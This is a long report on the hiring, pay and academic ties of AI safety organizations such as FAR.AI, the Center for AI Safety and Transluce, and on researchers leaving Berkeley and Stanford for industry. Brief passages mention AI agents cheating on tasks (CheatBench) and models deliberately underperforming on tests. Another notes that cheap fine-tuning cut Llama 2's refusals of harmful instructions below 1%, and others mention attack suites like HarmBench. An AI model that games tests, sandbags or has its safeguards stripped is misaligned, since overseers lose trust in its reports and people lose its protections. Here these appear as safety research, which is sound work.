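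An older, undated version of *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* lists 16 technical staff, ten of whom remained in November 2026. The other 15 people on the current list are new and include all seven whose background is unknown, so it's hard to tell whether FAR.AI now hires more or fewer people with doctorates. FAR.AI still has fewer than the 30 researchers it hoped to have by the end of 2026.

A similar count is not possible for the Center for AI Safety or Transluce, but the careers of some staff show how they joined.

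### Routes into a job

Steven Basart wrote papers with Dan Hendrycks, including the one on MMLU, before working for him, so Hendrycks already knew how well he worked. Basart earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago, where Hendrycks had been an undergraduate. He then worked on satellites at SpaceX and joined the center in May 2022, according to The Org's *Steven Basart*.

Co-authoring papers with a university group usually adds little to a doctorate as a signal, because most of the people who do so are the group's students. But a job can also lead to co-authorship. In its 2024 job posting *Research Engineer*, the Center for AI Safety told applicants that they would collaborate with academics at universities such as Stanford and Berkeley. A junior engineer could therefore earn the publications that a doctoral student would normally have.

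Long Phan took a less academic route. The Org's *Long Phan* lists internships at Twitter and Samsung, volunteer work for the AI company Hugging Face, and research for VietAI before a job at the center in March 2023. Phan is the first author of CheatBench, the center's test of whether AI agents cheat on their tasks.

Programs such as MATS offer another way into these organizations. Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski already had a doctorate from the Technical University of Berlin when she worked under Hendrycks at MATS, according to *Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski*. Her doctorate had already shown that she could do research, and MATS added experience in AI safety and a well-known mentor. She now works at FAR.AI. Koeller similarly gained experience in Anthropic's fellowship program, where he built tools for detecting models that deliberately do badly on tests. He now leads FAR.AI's group on closely related methods.

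Oskar Hollinsworth is the clearest case of someone hired after a training program instead of a doctorate. He worked as an algorithmic trader in Dublin, then studied language models under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. FAR.AI took him on as a research resident, according to an earlier version of his profile, *Oskar Hollinsworth*, and later made him a research engineer. The current version lists no doctorate. A residency gives the organization and the resident months to decide whether to continue, compared with a week for the work trial.

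These are only a few careers, but they match the job advertisements. Engineers can be hired with a fellowship or residency instead of a doctorate, while scientists usually have both.

### Is it better to hire people you know?

Referral bonuses are cheaper than paid work trials. If FAR.AI pays its candidates at the advertised rate, a one-week trial for a research lead costs roughly $3,300 to $5,200 and takes up the time of the staff who supervise it. FAR.AI may have to try out several people to fill one job. The Center for AI Safety pays $1,500 to anyone who refers a successful candidate, and only after the new employee has stayed for 90 days.

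Some evidence supports the argument that hiring by referral is more accurate than hiring from applications. MATS's application forms were poor predictors of how mentors later rated their fellows, and a mentor who has watched somebody work for three months knows much more about them than a stranger reading a form. But mentors can also favor people who think as they do, and none of these organizations seems to have published a comparison of referred employees with those who applied without a referral.

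FAR.AI's staff list shows a geographically varied team, with degrees from Oxford, Darmstadt, Melbourne and Singapore. This partly answers the objection that the same few people end up recommending everyone. Many of the engineers also came from ordinary technical jobs. *Jasper Timm* describes leading a team that built disease surveillance software for Sierra Leone's health ministry, and *Levon Avagyan* describes a career in robotics.

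These hires are somewhat less varied than they seem. Hollinsworth and Dombrowski had very different backgrounds, but each had worked under one of the best-known mentors in AI safety. An equally good trader who had never met Nanda would have had to rely on the programming test.

The center's rules exclude more candidates. It is open to people without a doctorate, but few people publish several papers at top conferences outside a university or a large AI company. Its preference for experiments also excludes most mathematicians and philosophers, who might question the center's approach in ways its own staff would not. For engineers, FAR.AI's combination of a programming test, interviews and a paid trial seems fairer, and probably worth the money. This process is harder to judge for research leads, because a week of work gives little evidence of whether someone's research agenda will succeed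 in three years.

### Competing with frontier labs

FAR.AI can't offer equity in a fast-growing company or access to the largest computing clusters, and it tells applicants for its research lead post that people who need either may be better suited to a for-profit lab. It does offer the freedom to speak publicly and a chance to direct millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers.

Pay has risen at the bottom of the scale. An early FAR.AI advertisement, *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)* (2022), gave a range of $80,000 to $175,000, compared with $100,000 to $190,000 on the later page. FAR.AI also shortened the programming test from 90 minutes to 72 and the work trial from one or two weeks to at most one. A shorter process would help if good candidates have other offers, and it also saves FAR.AI money.

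At the center, junior engineers started at $100,000 in 2024, while the lowest advertised research salary in mid-2026 was $140,000. Part of that 40% difference probably reflects more experienced hires, since the center now asks for several papers. In November 2023 it asked research scientists for a doctorate, five years of experience and one conference paper, according to Jobera (2023), a jobs site. By 2026 it had dropped the doctorate requirement for general research posts but kept it for senior ones.

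Transluce offered high salaries from early on. In its job posting *Research Scientist/Research Engineer*, from around the beginning of 2025, it offered $250,000 to $500,000, the same range as in June 2026. By September 2026, it wanted a people operations manager with experience recruiting "highly sought-after technical or research talent", according to its posting *People Operations Manager*.

None of these advertisements attributes the changes to frontier labs. Growth would also lead an organization to pay more and hire faster, and FAR.AI went from more than 30 staff to more than 50 over the same period. But the organizations recruit from the same pool as the labs. The center treats research at a leading lab as equal to several conference papers, and Koeller came to FAR.AI after Anthropic's fellowship. MATS's *Neil Chowdhury* describes a member of Transluce's founding team who had worked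 on safety at OpenAI.

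## How many people leave Berkeley and Stanford, and where they go

Whether spinouts drain Berkeley and Stanford depends on how many researchers they took and what those people would have done otherwise. Neither university seems to publish a count, but biographies and press reports name enough people for a rough estimate. Economists have studied the wider movement of AI researchers out of universities in much more detail.

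### Professors who took outside jobs

The table lists senior academics at the two universities who took a role at a spinout or an AI company between 2016 and November 2026. Its definition of relevance to AI safety is broad because companies also hire academics to work on policy and AI's economic effects.

| Name | University | Went to | When | University post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spinouts** | | | | |
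| Jacob Steinhardt | Berkeley | Transluce | 2024 | Kept |
| Dawn Song | Berkeley | Virtue AI (board) | 2024 | Kept |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Stanford | Virtue AI | 2024 | Kept |
| Carlos Guestrin | Stanford | Virtue AI | 2024 | Kept |
| **AI companies** | | | | |
| Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley | OpenAI | 2016–17 | Kept |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Google DeepMind | 2024 | Unclear |
| Dawn Song | Berkeley | Meta | June 2026 | Kept |
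| Sanmi Koyejo | Stanford | Meta | July 2026 | Kept |
| Jelani Nelson | Berkeley | Anthropic | 2026 | Unclear |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Stanford | Anthropic | August 2026 | Left one post, on leave from another |
| Chad Jones | Stanford | An AI company | 2026 | On leave |
| Andrew Hall | Stanford | Apparently an AI company | 2026 | Away for the year |

Dragan, who studies how robots and other AI systems should behave around people, is probably the clearest case of a university losing a safety researcher. She joined DeepMind for the data, computing power and budget that safety research on leading models requires, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. FAR.AI gives almost the same reason for working outside a university.

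Nelson chaired a department at Berkeley, but he designs algorithms for very large datasets, according to The Harvard Crimson, so his departure hardly counts as the loss of a safety researcher. Berkeley had hired him from Harvard in 2019, and a full count would have to subtract arrivals like his.

Cuéllar runs Anthropic's policy work and government relations. Social Science Space (2026) reported that he stepped down as director of Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences after what its board chair called a "very short tenure". Jones is an economist, and both he and Hall teach at Stanford's business school.

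Four people on the list took roles at spinouts and eight at AI companies, with Song and Koyejo in both groups. Without Nelson, Cuéllar, Jones and Hall, who do not mainly do technical safety research, each group has four. But this comparison gives Song's board seat at Virtue AI the same weight as her vice presidency at Meta, which must have taken far more of her time.

The list probably misses more company jobs than foundings, because organizations name their founders on their websites, while a professor who works at a lab one day a week may never appear in the press.

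An older and much larger count also found more professors joining companies than starting them. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 (29%) founded start-ups.

### Professors on leave

No public source shows anyone in the table resigning a professorship, though Dragan and Nelson may have done so. It is too early to tell how many will resign, because Stanford allows tenured professors two years of unpaid leave in every seven to work in the private sector, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). A professor who went on leave in the summer of 2026 can wait until the summer of 2028 to choose between the university and the company.

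Some professors who take leave to work in industry return, while others stay. Fei-Fei Li, for instance, took leave from Stanford to lead Google Cloud's AI work and later returned. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, took leave to work at Anthropic and then decided to stay there, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026).

Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor of computer science, expects most of his colleagues who are on leave at AI labs to stay in industry. He told The Information that after using a company's resources, he would find it very hard to return to students with so little equipment (summarized by 张 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*). Gonzalez knows these colleagues, so his guess is some evidence of what they will do, but he is also describing his own frustration.

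Before ChatGPT, the big corporate labs often let professors keep at least a part-time university appointment, according to Fortune (2025). Professors disagree about whether this has become rarer. Bari, of New York University, thinks it has and blames competition for talent. If so, a professor who might once have split the week between Berkeley and a lab now has to take full leave, and Berkeley loses all of their teaching while they are away.

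### The hiring wave of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the press described a rush of professors into AI companies. Most of the published figures come from a few original articles. The largest, which 爱范儿 repeats, is The Atlantic's rough count of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. That count includes people who moved years ago and covers every university and subject, so it can't show how many safety researchers left Berkeley or Stanford in 2026.

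张 names four of the professors The Information listed, and only Koyejo came from Berkeley or Stanford. Song is not among the four, although Meta hired her and Koyejo from the same company, so even a careful reader of the coverage could easily undercount. Gonzalez told The Information that faculty departures had risen sharply in 2026. Six of the eight company jobs in the table date from that year, which fits that account, though recent moves are also easier to find.

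The Washington Post reported that AI companies had hired economists from Stanford, the University of Chicago and the University of Virginia, all of whom were on leave. The article, reprinted in Jewish World Review as *AI poaching*, also covers Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist who took leave to join OpenAI's safety division. His move may have given AI safety a new researcher without taking one from a university, but a simple count of departures would record it as a loss.

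Nobody seems to know how many professors refuse these offers. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) describes academics who chose not to join the labs, but such people rarely make the news.

### Doctoral graduates

Students are harder to count than professors because most of them graduate and take a job without any press coverage. The careers of seven people with doctorates from the two universities are well documented:

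| Graduate | Doctorate | Later career |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Critch | Berkeley | Jane Street and MIRI, then the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley | OpenAI, then the Alignment Research Center |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | OpenAI, then a Berkeley professorship |
| Dan Hendrycks | Berkeley | Center for AI Safety |
| Adam Gleave | Berkeley | FAR.AI |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | Berkeley | Hortus AI |
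| Chris Cundy | Stanford | FAR.AI |

Of these people, only Steinhardt became a professor. But most of them are well known because they founded something, so they are a very poor sample of graduates in general. A better study would record the first job of everyone who finished a doctorate under Russell, Song or Steinhardt. It could start with the former students listed on the Center for Human-Compatible AI's website.

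National figures suggest what such a study might find. In 2011, about 41% of new AI PhDs went into industry and 42% into academia. By 2022, the year Hendrycks left Berkeley, 71% went into industry and only 20% into academia, according to Stanford AI Index figures quoted by 爱范儿. A safety researcher who finished a doctorate that year therefore entered a job market where most new AI PhDs left academia anyway.

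### A study of 42,000 researchers

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. A database of papers loses track of people who stop publishing, as many do when they join a company. Government job records keep following them, but don't show who does AI research. Akcigit and colleagues combined the two:

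1. They took authors' names and employers from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers.
2. They searched US Census records for people with the same name living within 50 miles of that employer.
3. If several people matched, they checked who had actually worked for the employer within two years of the paper's publication.

They found a match for 63% of the author names on papers. They counted someone as an AI researcher if that person had published most in AI or a closely related field, such as data science.

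The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Most who left universities were young. In 2021, 6.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 moved to industry, compared with 1.1% of those aged 40 or over. At these rates, about 29 of every 100 younger researchers would leave within five years, and about 5 of every 100 older ones. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

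These rates overstate how many professors leave. People enter the data when they publish their first paper, and universities employ many doctoral students as teaching or research assistants. A student who graduates and joins Google can therefore be counted as leaving academia, even though Berkeley never planned to keep that student.

After 2017, young researchers moved more often to established companies, which Akcigit and colleagues define as those over 20 years old with more than 1,000 employees. The yearly rate rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues link the change to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published that year. Transformers improve with more data and computing power, which large companies had in abundance.

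The definition of an established company is poorly suited to studying frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic are much too young to qualify, and Meta, founded in 2004, was still too young in 2021. Google, founded in 1998, would have passed the 20-year mark at about the time of the increase. Google's change of category may explain part of the increase, but moves to younger employers would then have fallen unless other companies made up the difference.

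### The pay gap

Pay grew much faster in industry than in universities, especially for top earners. The figures below are yearly earnings at the threshold of the top 1%, in 2015 dollars.

| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Difference | $294,000 | about $1.5 million |

The true difference is probably larger because the job records leave out unexercised stock options and gains on shares. Most people who move get far less than this. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that three years after moving to industry, AI researchers earned about 63% more than those who had moved between universities.

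The spinouts pay more than universities but less than frontier labs. Transluce's highest advertised salary, $600,000 for a vice president of engineering, is less than a third of what the top industry researchers earned in 2021, even before adjusting for inflation. A spinout would struggle to outbid a frontier lab for a famous professor, but it can easily outbid a university for someone finishing a doctorate. Harvard pays its computer science doctoral students $4,205 a month, or about $50,000 a year, according to a press report quoted in Michael Parekh's newsletter.

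Company pay has risen a lot since the data end. Sanders and Schneier (2026) wrote in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* that Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. That person had co-founded a start-up, so the offer is weak evidence of what a typical professor could expect. Sanders and Schneier also describe companies hiring a start-up's best people without buying the start-up, much as Meta did with Virtue AI.

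### What changes after a move

To estimate how a move affects research, Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left a university for industry with people who moved from one university to another. This is fairer than comparing those who left with people who stayed, because both groups had decided to change jobs. They also compared people of the same age, in the same field and in the same year.

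Three years after the move, the people who had gone to industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison would predict, and obtaining about 530% more patents. The second number is less dramatic than it sounds because they had so few patents to begin with:

| Per year | Before the move | With the estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.09 | about 0.7 |
| Patents | 0.06 | about 0.4 |

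A typical move therefore reduces published papers by about 1.4 a year and adds about a third of a patent. The estimate for papers is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 71% fewer. The estimate for patents is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from an increase of about 120% to one of more than 1,700%.

The comparison covers only people who stayed in industry for at least four years, so it can't show how a two-year leave or a summer at Meta affects someone's research.

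The data end in 2021, before the Center for AI Safety or FAR.AI existed, so they can't support conclusions about either organization. Akcigit and colleagues also count any employer outside universities as industry, which would group a researcher who left Berkeley for a safety nonprofit with one who joined Google. The nonprofits publish much of their research, so moving to one probably reduces a researcher's output of papers less than moving to a company does, and might not reduce it at all.

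The study is more useful for understanding professors who keep their university posts. The share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside universities rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, while the share among scientists in general hardly changed. The real figure is probably higher, because the records miss most consulting. Many other professors have outside work, but Steinhardt's double role is unusual in its scale because few run a nonprofit.

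### Accepted and rejected papers

In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied whether companies hire people who were going to leave universities anyway or hire them in response to a particular success. They used data on 150,000 computer scientists from 2005 to 2020 to compare people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected.

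The comparison works best if luck decides whether some papers are accepted, and it probably does. In the 2014 conference experiment that Hendrycks and Woodside discussed, two committees often disagreed about the same papers. Two equally able researchers can easily get different decisions, so a later difference in their careers is reasonable evidence of the effect of publication.

Having a paper accepted made authors 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to move to a top technology firm over the next one to three years. The effect was stronger for men, while women who were students or postdocs became more likely to get a tenure-track job. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that, because of moves to top firms, about 1,000 fewer AI papers are published each year, along with 2,000 fewer in other areas of computer science.

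Some of the spinouts, like large companies, look for researchers who have published. The Center for AI Safety wants people with several conference papers, so its ideal candidates are also the most likely to have an offer from a large company. A researcher who joins the center may well have otherwise gone to Google rather than stayed at Berkeley.

Berkeley and Stanford probably lose more people than average, so national exit rates may be too low for them. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to go to industry, and many of the people who study or teach AI at the two universities fit that description. The paper also found that scholars' research tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved.

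### Where the founders would have gone

None of these studies shows what Hendrycks or Gleave would have done without a new organization to run. A founder who would otherwise have joined OpenAI cost the universities nothing by starting a nonprofit, while one who would have become a professor cost them a whole career. The expected loss can be put as:

expected loss = number of founders × chance that each would have stayed in academia

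Critch, Christiano, Hendrycks and Gleave, who all have Berkeley doctorates, founded or co-founded four of the nonprofits. The expected loss is 0.8 of an academic career at the 2022 rate of 20%, or 1.7 careers at the 2011 rate of 42%. Critch and Christiano had taken jobs outside universities before they founded anything, so it is more sensible to exclude them, which lowers the range to 0.4–0.8. The loss would often fall on another university, since Berkeley hires few of its own graduates as professors.

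Founders aren't average graduates. Hendrycks was the lead author of one of the most widely used tests in AI, and his chance of a professorship must have been far better than one in five. But companies would have wanted him for the same reasons, and Miserocchi and colleagues found that conference papers predict moves to top firms more strongly than moves into academia. Even if Hendrycks and Gleave would both have become professors otherwise, academia lost two people. By comparison, if Berkeley and Stanford together produced just 50 AI PhD graduates in a year, companies would hire about 35 of them at the 2022 rate.

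How much a university loses when a serving professor starts an organization depends on how the professor would otherwise have spent their time. Steinhardt had worked at OpenAI, but he seems unlikely to have returned to an AI company, since he and Schwettmann argued in Transluce's founding letter that such companies can't be the main judges of their own safety. Without Transluce he would probably have spent more time at Berkeley, so the case that the university lost something is stronger for him than for any of the graduates.

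Founding Virtue AI seems to have led Song and Koyejo to Meta. Meta might have approached Song anyway, since she is one of the best-known researchers in computer security. But a company can more easily hire a professor for a specific purpose if the professor has a working product and a staff rather than a group of students. Founding an organization may therefore lead some professors to a frontier lab, even if they never intended to join one.

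Hiring by the spinouts probably adds little to the total, since few of FAR.AI's technical staff have a known tie to either university.

Fewer spinouts also probably wouldn't mean more safety researchers at universities, because universities are short of computing power. Dragan and FAR.AI give nearly the same reason for working outside them. If FAR.AI closed, the people who joined it for its engineers and computing would still need both, and Google DeepMind has far more of them than Berkeley. Those who value the freedom to publish might return to a university, but they would have to run smaller experiments.

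Funders could replace some of this guesswork with evidence. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund presumably have records of applicants who narrowly missed getting money to start a safety organization. If most of them later joined frontier labs, the spinouts have probably taken very little from universities. The complaint about a drain would be much stronger if most stayed in academia. There may be only a few dozen such applicants, but that would still be several times the number of founders.

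## What the universities lose and what they get back

When a professor leaves for a company or nonprofit, the university can usually find someone to teach the lecture course by the next term. Doctoral supervision is harder to replace, because students come to work with a particular person and may be halfway through a thesis. Teaching can also have unplanned effects, as when SERI and MATS grew out of an undergraduate course at Stanford.

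### Eight students, five years each

The numbers in this example are invented and don't describe Steinhardt or anyone else. Suppose a professor has eight doctoral students who each stay five years, so on average 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 students graduate each year and 1.6 new ones arrive. The professor then co-founds a nonprofit and takes half as many new students.

| | Full intake | Half intake | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
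| Students admitted, years 1–10 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Doctorates, years 1–5 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Doctorates, years 6–10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

If a professor admits fewer students, the number graduating does not fall for five years, because the existing students finish on schedule. Transluce launched in October 2024, so even if it had halved Steinhardt's intake at Berkeley, the number of his students graduating would not have fallen yet.

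The eight missing students would have done 40 years of supervised research, at five years each. A MATS fellow does 12 weeks, or 0.23 of a year, so it would take about 173 fellows to replace them, or 55 if each fellow also did a six-month extension. FAR.AI planned to support more than 20 fellows a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Twenty fellows a year, staying three months each, would do 50 years of research in a decade. But fellows who would have found equally good training anyway don't count toward replacing the lost research. To replace all 40 years in that decade, 80% of FAR.AI's fellows would have to be people without such an alternative, or 40% if fellowships lasted six months.

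Joint projects can also make up for the loss. If each missing student would have led one paper a year, the universities lose 40 papers, and a spinout could replace them with four joint projects a year that university researchers couldn't have done alone.

But none of this produces doctorates, which universities normally require of their professors. A spinout that trains hundreds of fellows can therefore replace the lost research and still leave fewer people qualified to supervise the next generation of researchers.

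### Who is free to criticize

A tenured professor can publish an embarrassing result about OpenAI without asking OpenAI's permission. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former employee who described the company's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. He said it influenced which projects people took on, since few want to spend months on a paper they may never publish. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports a similar concern among some observers that corporate backing could distort the research of economists who join AI companies.

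Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas chose not to work for AI companies. In their September 2026 essay, they call the concentration of expertise inside the labs the "Silicon Tower" and warn that society may lose the people who know enough to govern it. They point out that lab researchers use models months ahead of the public ones. Outsiders are often criticizing a model that its developer has already replaced internally. OpenAI reports that its median researcher gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day of human labor.

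This argument applies well to the frontier labs but fairly poorly to the spinouts. Steinhardt can still criticize OpenAI, and Transluce does so regularly.

Transformer makes a different complaint, arguing that safety nonprofits share a small circle of donors and friends and often skip peer review, so bad ideas survive too easily. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the article is criticizing other grantees of its own funder. The criticism about peer review doesn't fit the Center for AI Safety well, since two big machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, accepted four of its papers in 2024, but the criticism about donors fits much better.

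Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, worries that the flow of talent into closed labs will make it harder for the West to compete with China's open models, according to 张. One of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford had developed an open model, Marin 32B, before Koyejo went to Meta. Here too, the companies do more harm than the spinouts, which mostly publish their tools.

### The compute cluster

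The Center for AI Safety's free computing cluster is probably the most valuable thing universities get back. The center's *AISN #45* (2024) reports that by the end of 2024 the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers with more than 4,000 citations. Of those papers, 77 were from 2024. These are the center's own numbers, and some of the papers would have appeared without its help. But four extra papers a year were enough to fill the gap in the illustration, and that is about 5% of the 2024 total.

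The cluster has 256 A100 chips, graphics processors (GPUs) that researchers use to train and run AI models. That is a lot for a university group, but Transformer estimates that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, roughly 400 times as many.

Useful safety research can be much cheaper than that. In one project on the cluster, researchers showed that a few hundred dollars was enough to cut Llama 2's refusals of harmful instructions to below 1%. The finding came up in Senator Chuck Schumer's forums on AI in Congress.

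The Center for AI Safety's compute cluster has become much harder to access. By September 2025, the center limited new outside users to researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, according to its *Compute Cluster*. Its *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, a form intended mainly for professors, takes no applications. The center still advertised the cluster on its home page in November 2026, but a professor without a Schmidt grant probably can't join.

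### Where the help goes

FAR.AI gives academics money instead of machines. Open Philanthropy recommended $12 million for these grants in June 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* names four recipients. Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley studies how to explain the decisions of superhuman AI in games such as chess and Go. The other three, at UC Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich, work on attacks against AI systems and ways to defend against those attacks. FAR.AI's later overview, *Programs*, lists the same four without amounts, so it's unclear how much of the $12 million has reached academics.

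These grants and the cluster's public lists give a rough count of who benefits. Of the 52 projects on the cluster's list with named authors, 15 involve a Berkeley or Stanford professor. Thirteen involve a Berkeley professor (Song, Dragan, Sergey Levine or David Wagner) and four a Stanford one (Koyejo, Chelsea Finn or Dorsa Sadigh), including two that involve both universities.

| Help from spinouts | Berkeley or Stanford | Everyone else | Berkeley and Stanford's share |
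|---|---|---|---|
| Professors on the cluster's list | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| Projects on the cluster's list | 15 | 37 | 29% |
| FAR.AI grants | 1 | 3 | 25% |

The three lists are short and incomplete, but the share is about a quarter in each. That is large for two universities, but most of the help still goes to places that didn't lose the founders, which is fine for the field but less so for Berkeley.

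The help may also be going to a fairly small group. FAR.AI considers only researchers whom established experts nominate, and says it can't evaluate more. Wenbo Guo of UC Santa Barbara has one of its four grants and is an author of four projects on the cluster's list. At least six professors who co-wrote the center's *A Definition of AGI*, including Song, also appear on that list. Free computing is a natural way to start a collaboration, but a professor who depends on it may hesitate to criticize the center's benchmarks.

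Only three of the 52 projects have both Hendrycks and a Berkeley or Stanford professor as authors. Co-supervision is harder to find. Steinhardt, who has roles at both Berkeley and Transluce, is the obvious case, but neither seems to publish how many students he supervises or where they work.

### Courses and free tools

Hendrycks spent eight months on a course called Introduction to ML Safety. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* explains that the course's lectures, readings and assignments make it easier for a university to adopt. The announcement also criticizes most earlier material for assuming readers were already open to the idea of existential risk from AI.

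Hendrycks's textbook for a broader audience, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), is free online. The Center for AI Safety ran an online course based on it with 240 participants in 2024, and by November 2026 it was advertising the course as training more than 1,000 people. Coursera also hosts a shorter free version, which is probably the new introductory course mentioned in the center's *AI Safety Newsletter* of October 2026. The center does not report how many people finish or how many universities teach any of this material.

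The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* lists $2,000 scholarships for undergraduates and master's students who have found a mentor for safety research. That is a decent sum for a student, but students who can't find a mentor don't qualify, and finding one gets harder each time a professor cuts back on supervision.

Universities can use the center's free software without applying for it. For example, a doctoral student anywhere can run HarmBench, the center's standard set of attacks for testing language models. The center reports that the US and UK AI safety institutes also relied on it when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

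### Coming back

Few people, if any, seem to have left FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety or Transluce for a professorship. The three organizations are young, so this could change. Steinhardt did go from OpenAI to a Berkeley professorship, but that was before Transluce existed.

Universities can also recruit from one another. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, joins Berkeley in 2027. This gives Berkeley an independent critic but doesn't bring back anyone it lost. *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) describes strong demand for philosophers who study AI, in an otherwise very poor job market for the humanities. These philosophers could help with questions such as what counts as a lie, but few of them could supervise a thesis on adversarial attacks.

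Joey Gonzalez, the Berkeley professor who doubts that his colleagues on leave will return, told The Information that professors on leave are supposed to learn things in industry that they couldn't learn on campus, then come back and teach them to students. If most stay in industry, the university has held their posts open and students miss out on that teaching. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, also worries about losing faculty. Computing power, data and the prospect of valuable shares draw professors to industry, according to The News International.

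People who left tend to cite resources and speed. Training a frontier model takes chips and a large team of expensive engineers, and Gleave told Transformer that university computer science "is not structured to support that". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields.

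David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, agrees that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models. Transformer adds that some company employees have little more access than academics do, so a few who leave academia may be disappointed. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher about to become a professor at Boston University, said that "academia is not hurting for students". If she is right, academia is short of supervisors, and losing one does more harm than it would in a field with few applicants.

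### What might help

**Joint posts** keep some supervision on campus, and Steinhardt's shows that a professor can run a sizable nonprofit without resigning. A university could check whether such a post is working by counting the doctoral students the professor has admitted since taking the second job. If the post is with a frontier lab, the university should insist on the right to publish, because a professor whose papers the company can block is no longer an independent critic, even if they still supervise students.

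**Limits on leave** are harder to get right. Stanford allows two years in every seven. If the professor in the illustration admitted no doctoral students during those two years, there would be 3.2 fewer of them. A stricter limit would prevent some of that loss but would push other professors to resign. A resignation isn't always worse for the university than leave, because the university can fill the vacant post, though a new professor needs years to build a group. Longer leave looks like a mistake if Gonzalez is right about his colleagues.

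**Public computing** addresses the shortage of computing power that Dragan and FAR.AI both gave as their reason for working outside a university. Academic labs built about 65% of large machine learning models in the early 2010s and less than 10% in the 2020s, according to 爱范儿. Sanders and Schneier recommend following Switzerland, where two universities and the national supercomputing center built Apertus, a language model with open code, data and weights. Apertus isn't meant to compete with frontier models.

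A public cluster of a few hundred or a few thousand chips would greatly help the researchers who can no longer join the Center for AI Safety's cluster. It probably wouldn't have kept Dragan at Berkeley full-time, since no public cluster can give researchers access to a company's unreleased system.

**Money for safety faculty** seems the most promising remedy, provided that it pays for professors as well as projects. At Harvard's rate of about $50,000 a year, five years of stipends for the eight missing students in the illustration would cost $2 million, before tuition and overhead. FAR.AI's $12 million is six times that amount, but the students would still need professors to supervise them. Federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, according to Transformer, so the money would have to come mostly from donors. The AI Safety Fund already supports universities such as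 Caltech and Morgan State, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. But its grants are for projects, and the fund has ties to the AI companies, so they are a poor basis for a permanent post held by an independent critic.

Sanders and Schneier would rather raise pay for doctoral students and postdocs than bid for famous professors. This makes sense because younger researchers are much more likely to leave. They also want tenure committees to reward people who maintain open software or advise governments. They cite evidence that companies can pay about 20% less if they let researchers publish. Akcigit and colleagues estimated that industry pays 63% more than universities, so a 20% cut would still leave company salaries about 30% higher. The freedom to publish might therefore be worth roughly half the pay gap to a typical researcher, but it would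 hardly matter next to Meta's largest offers.
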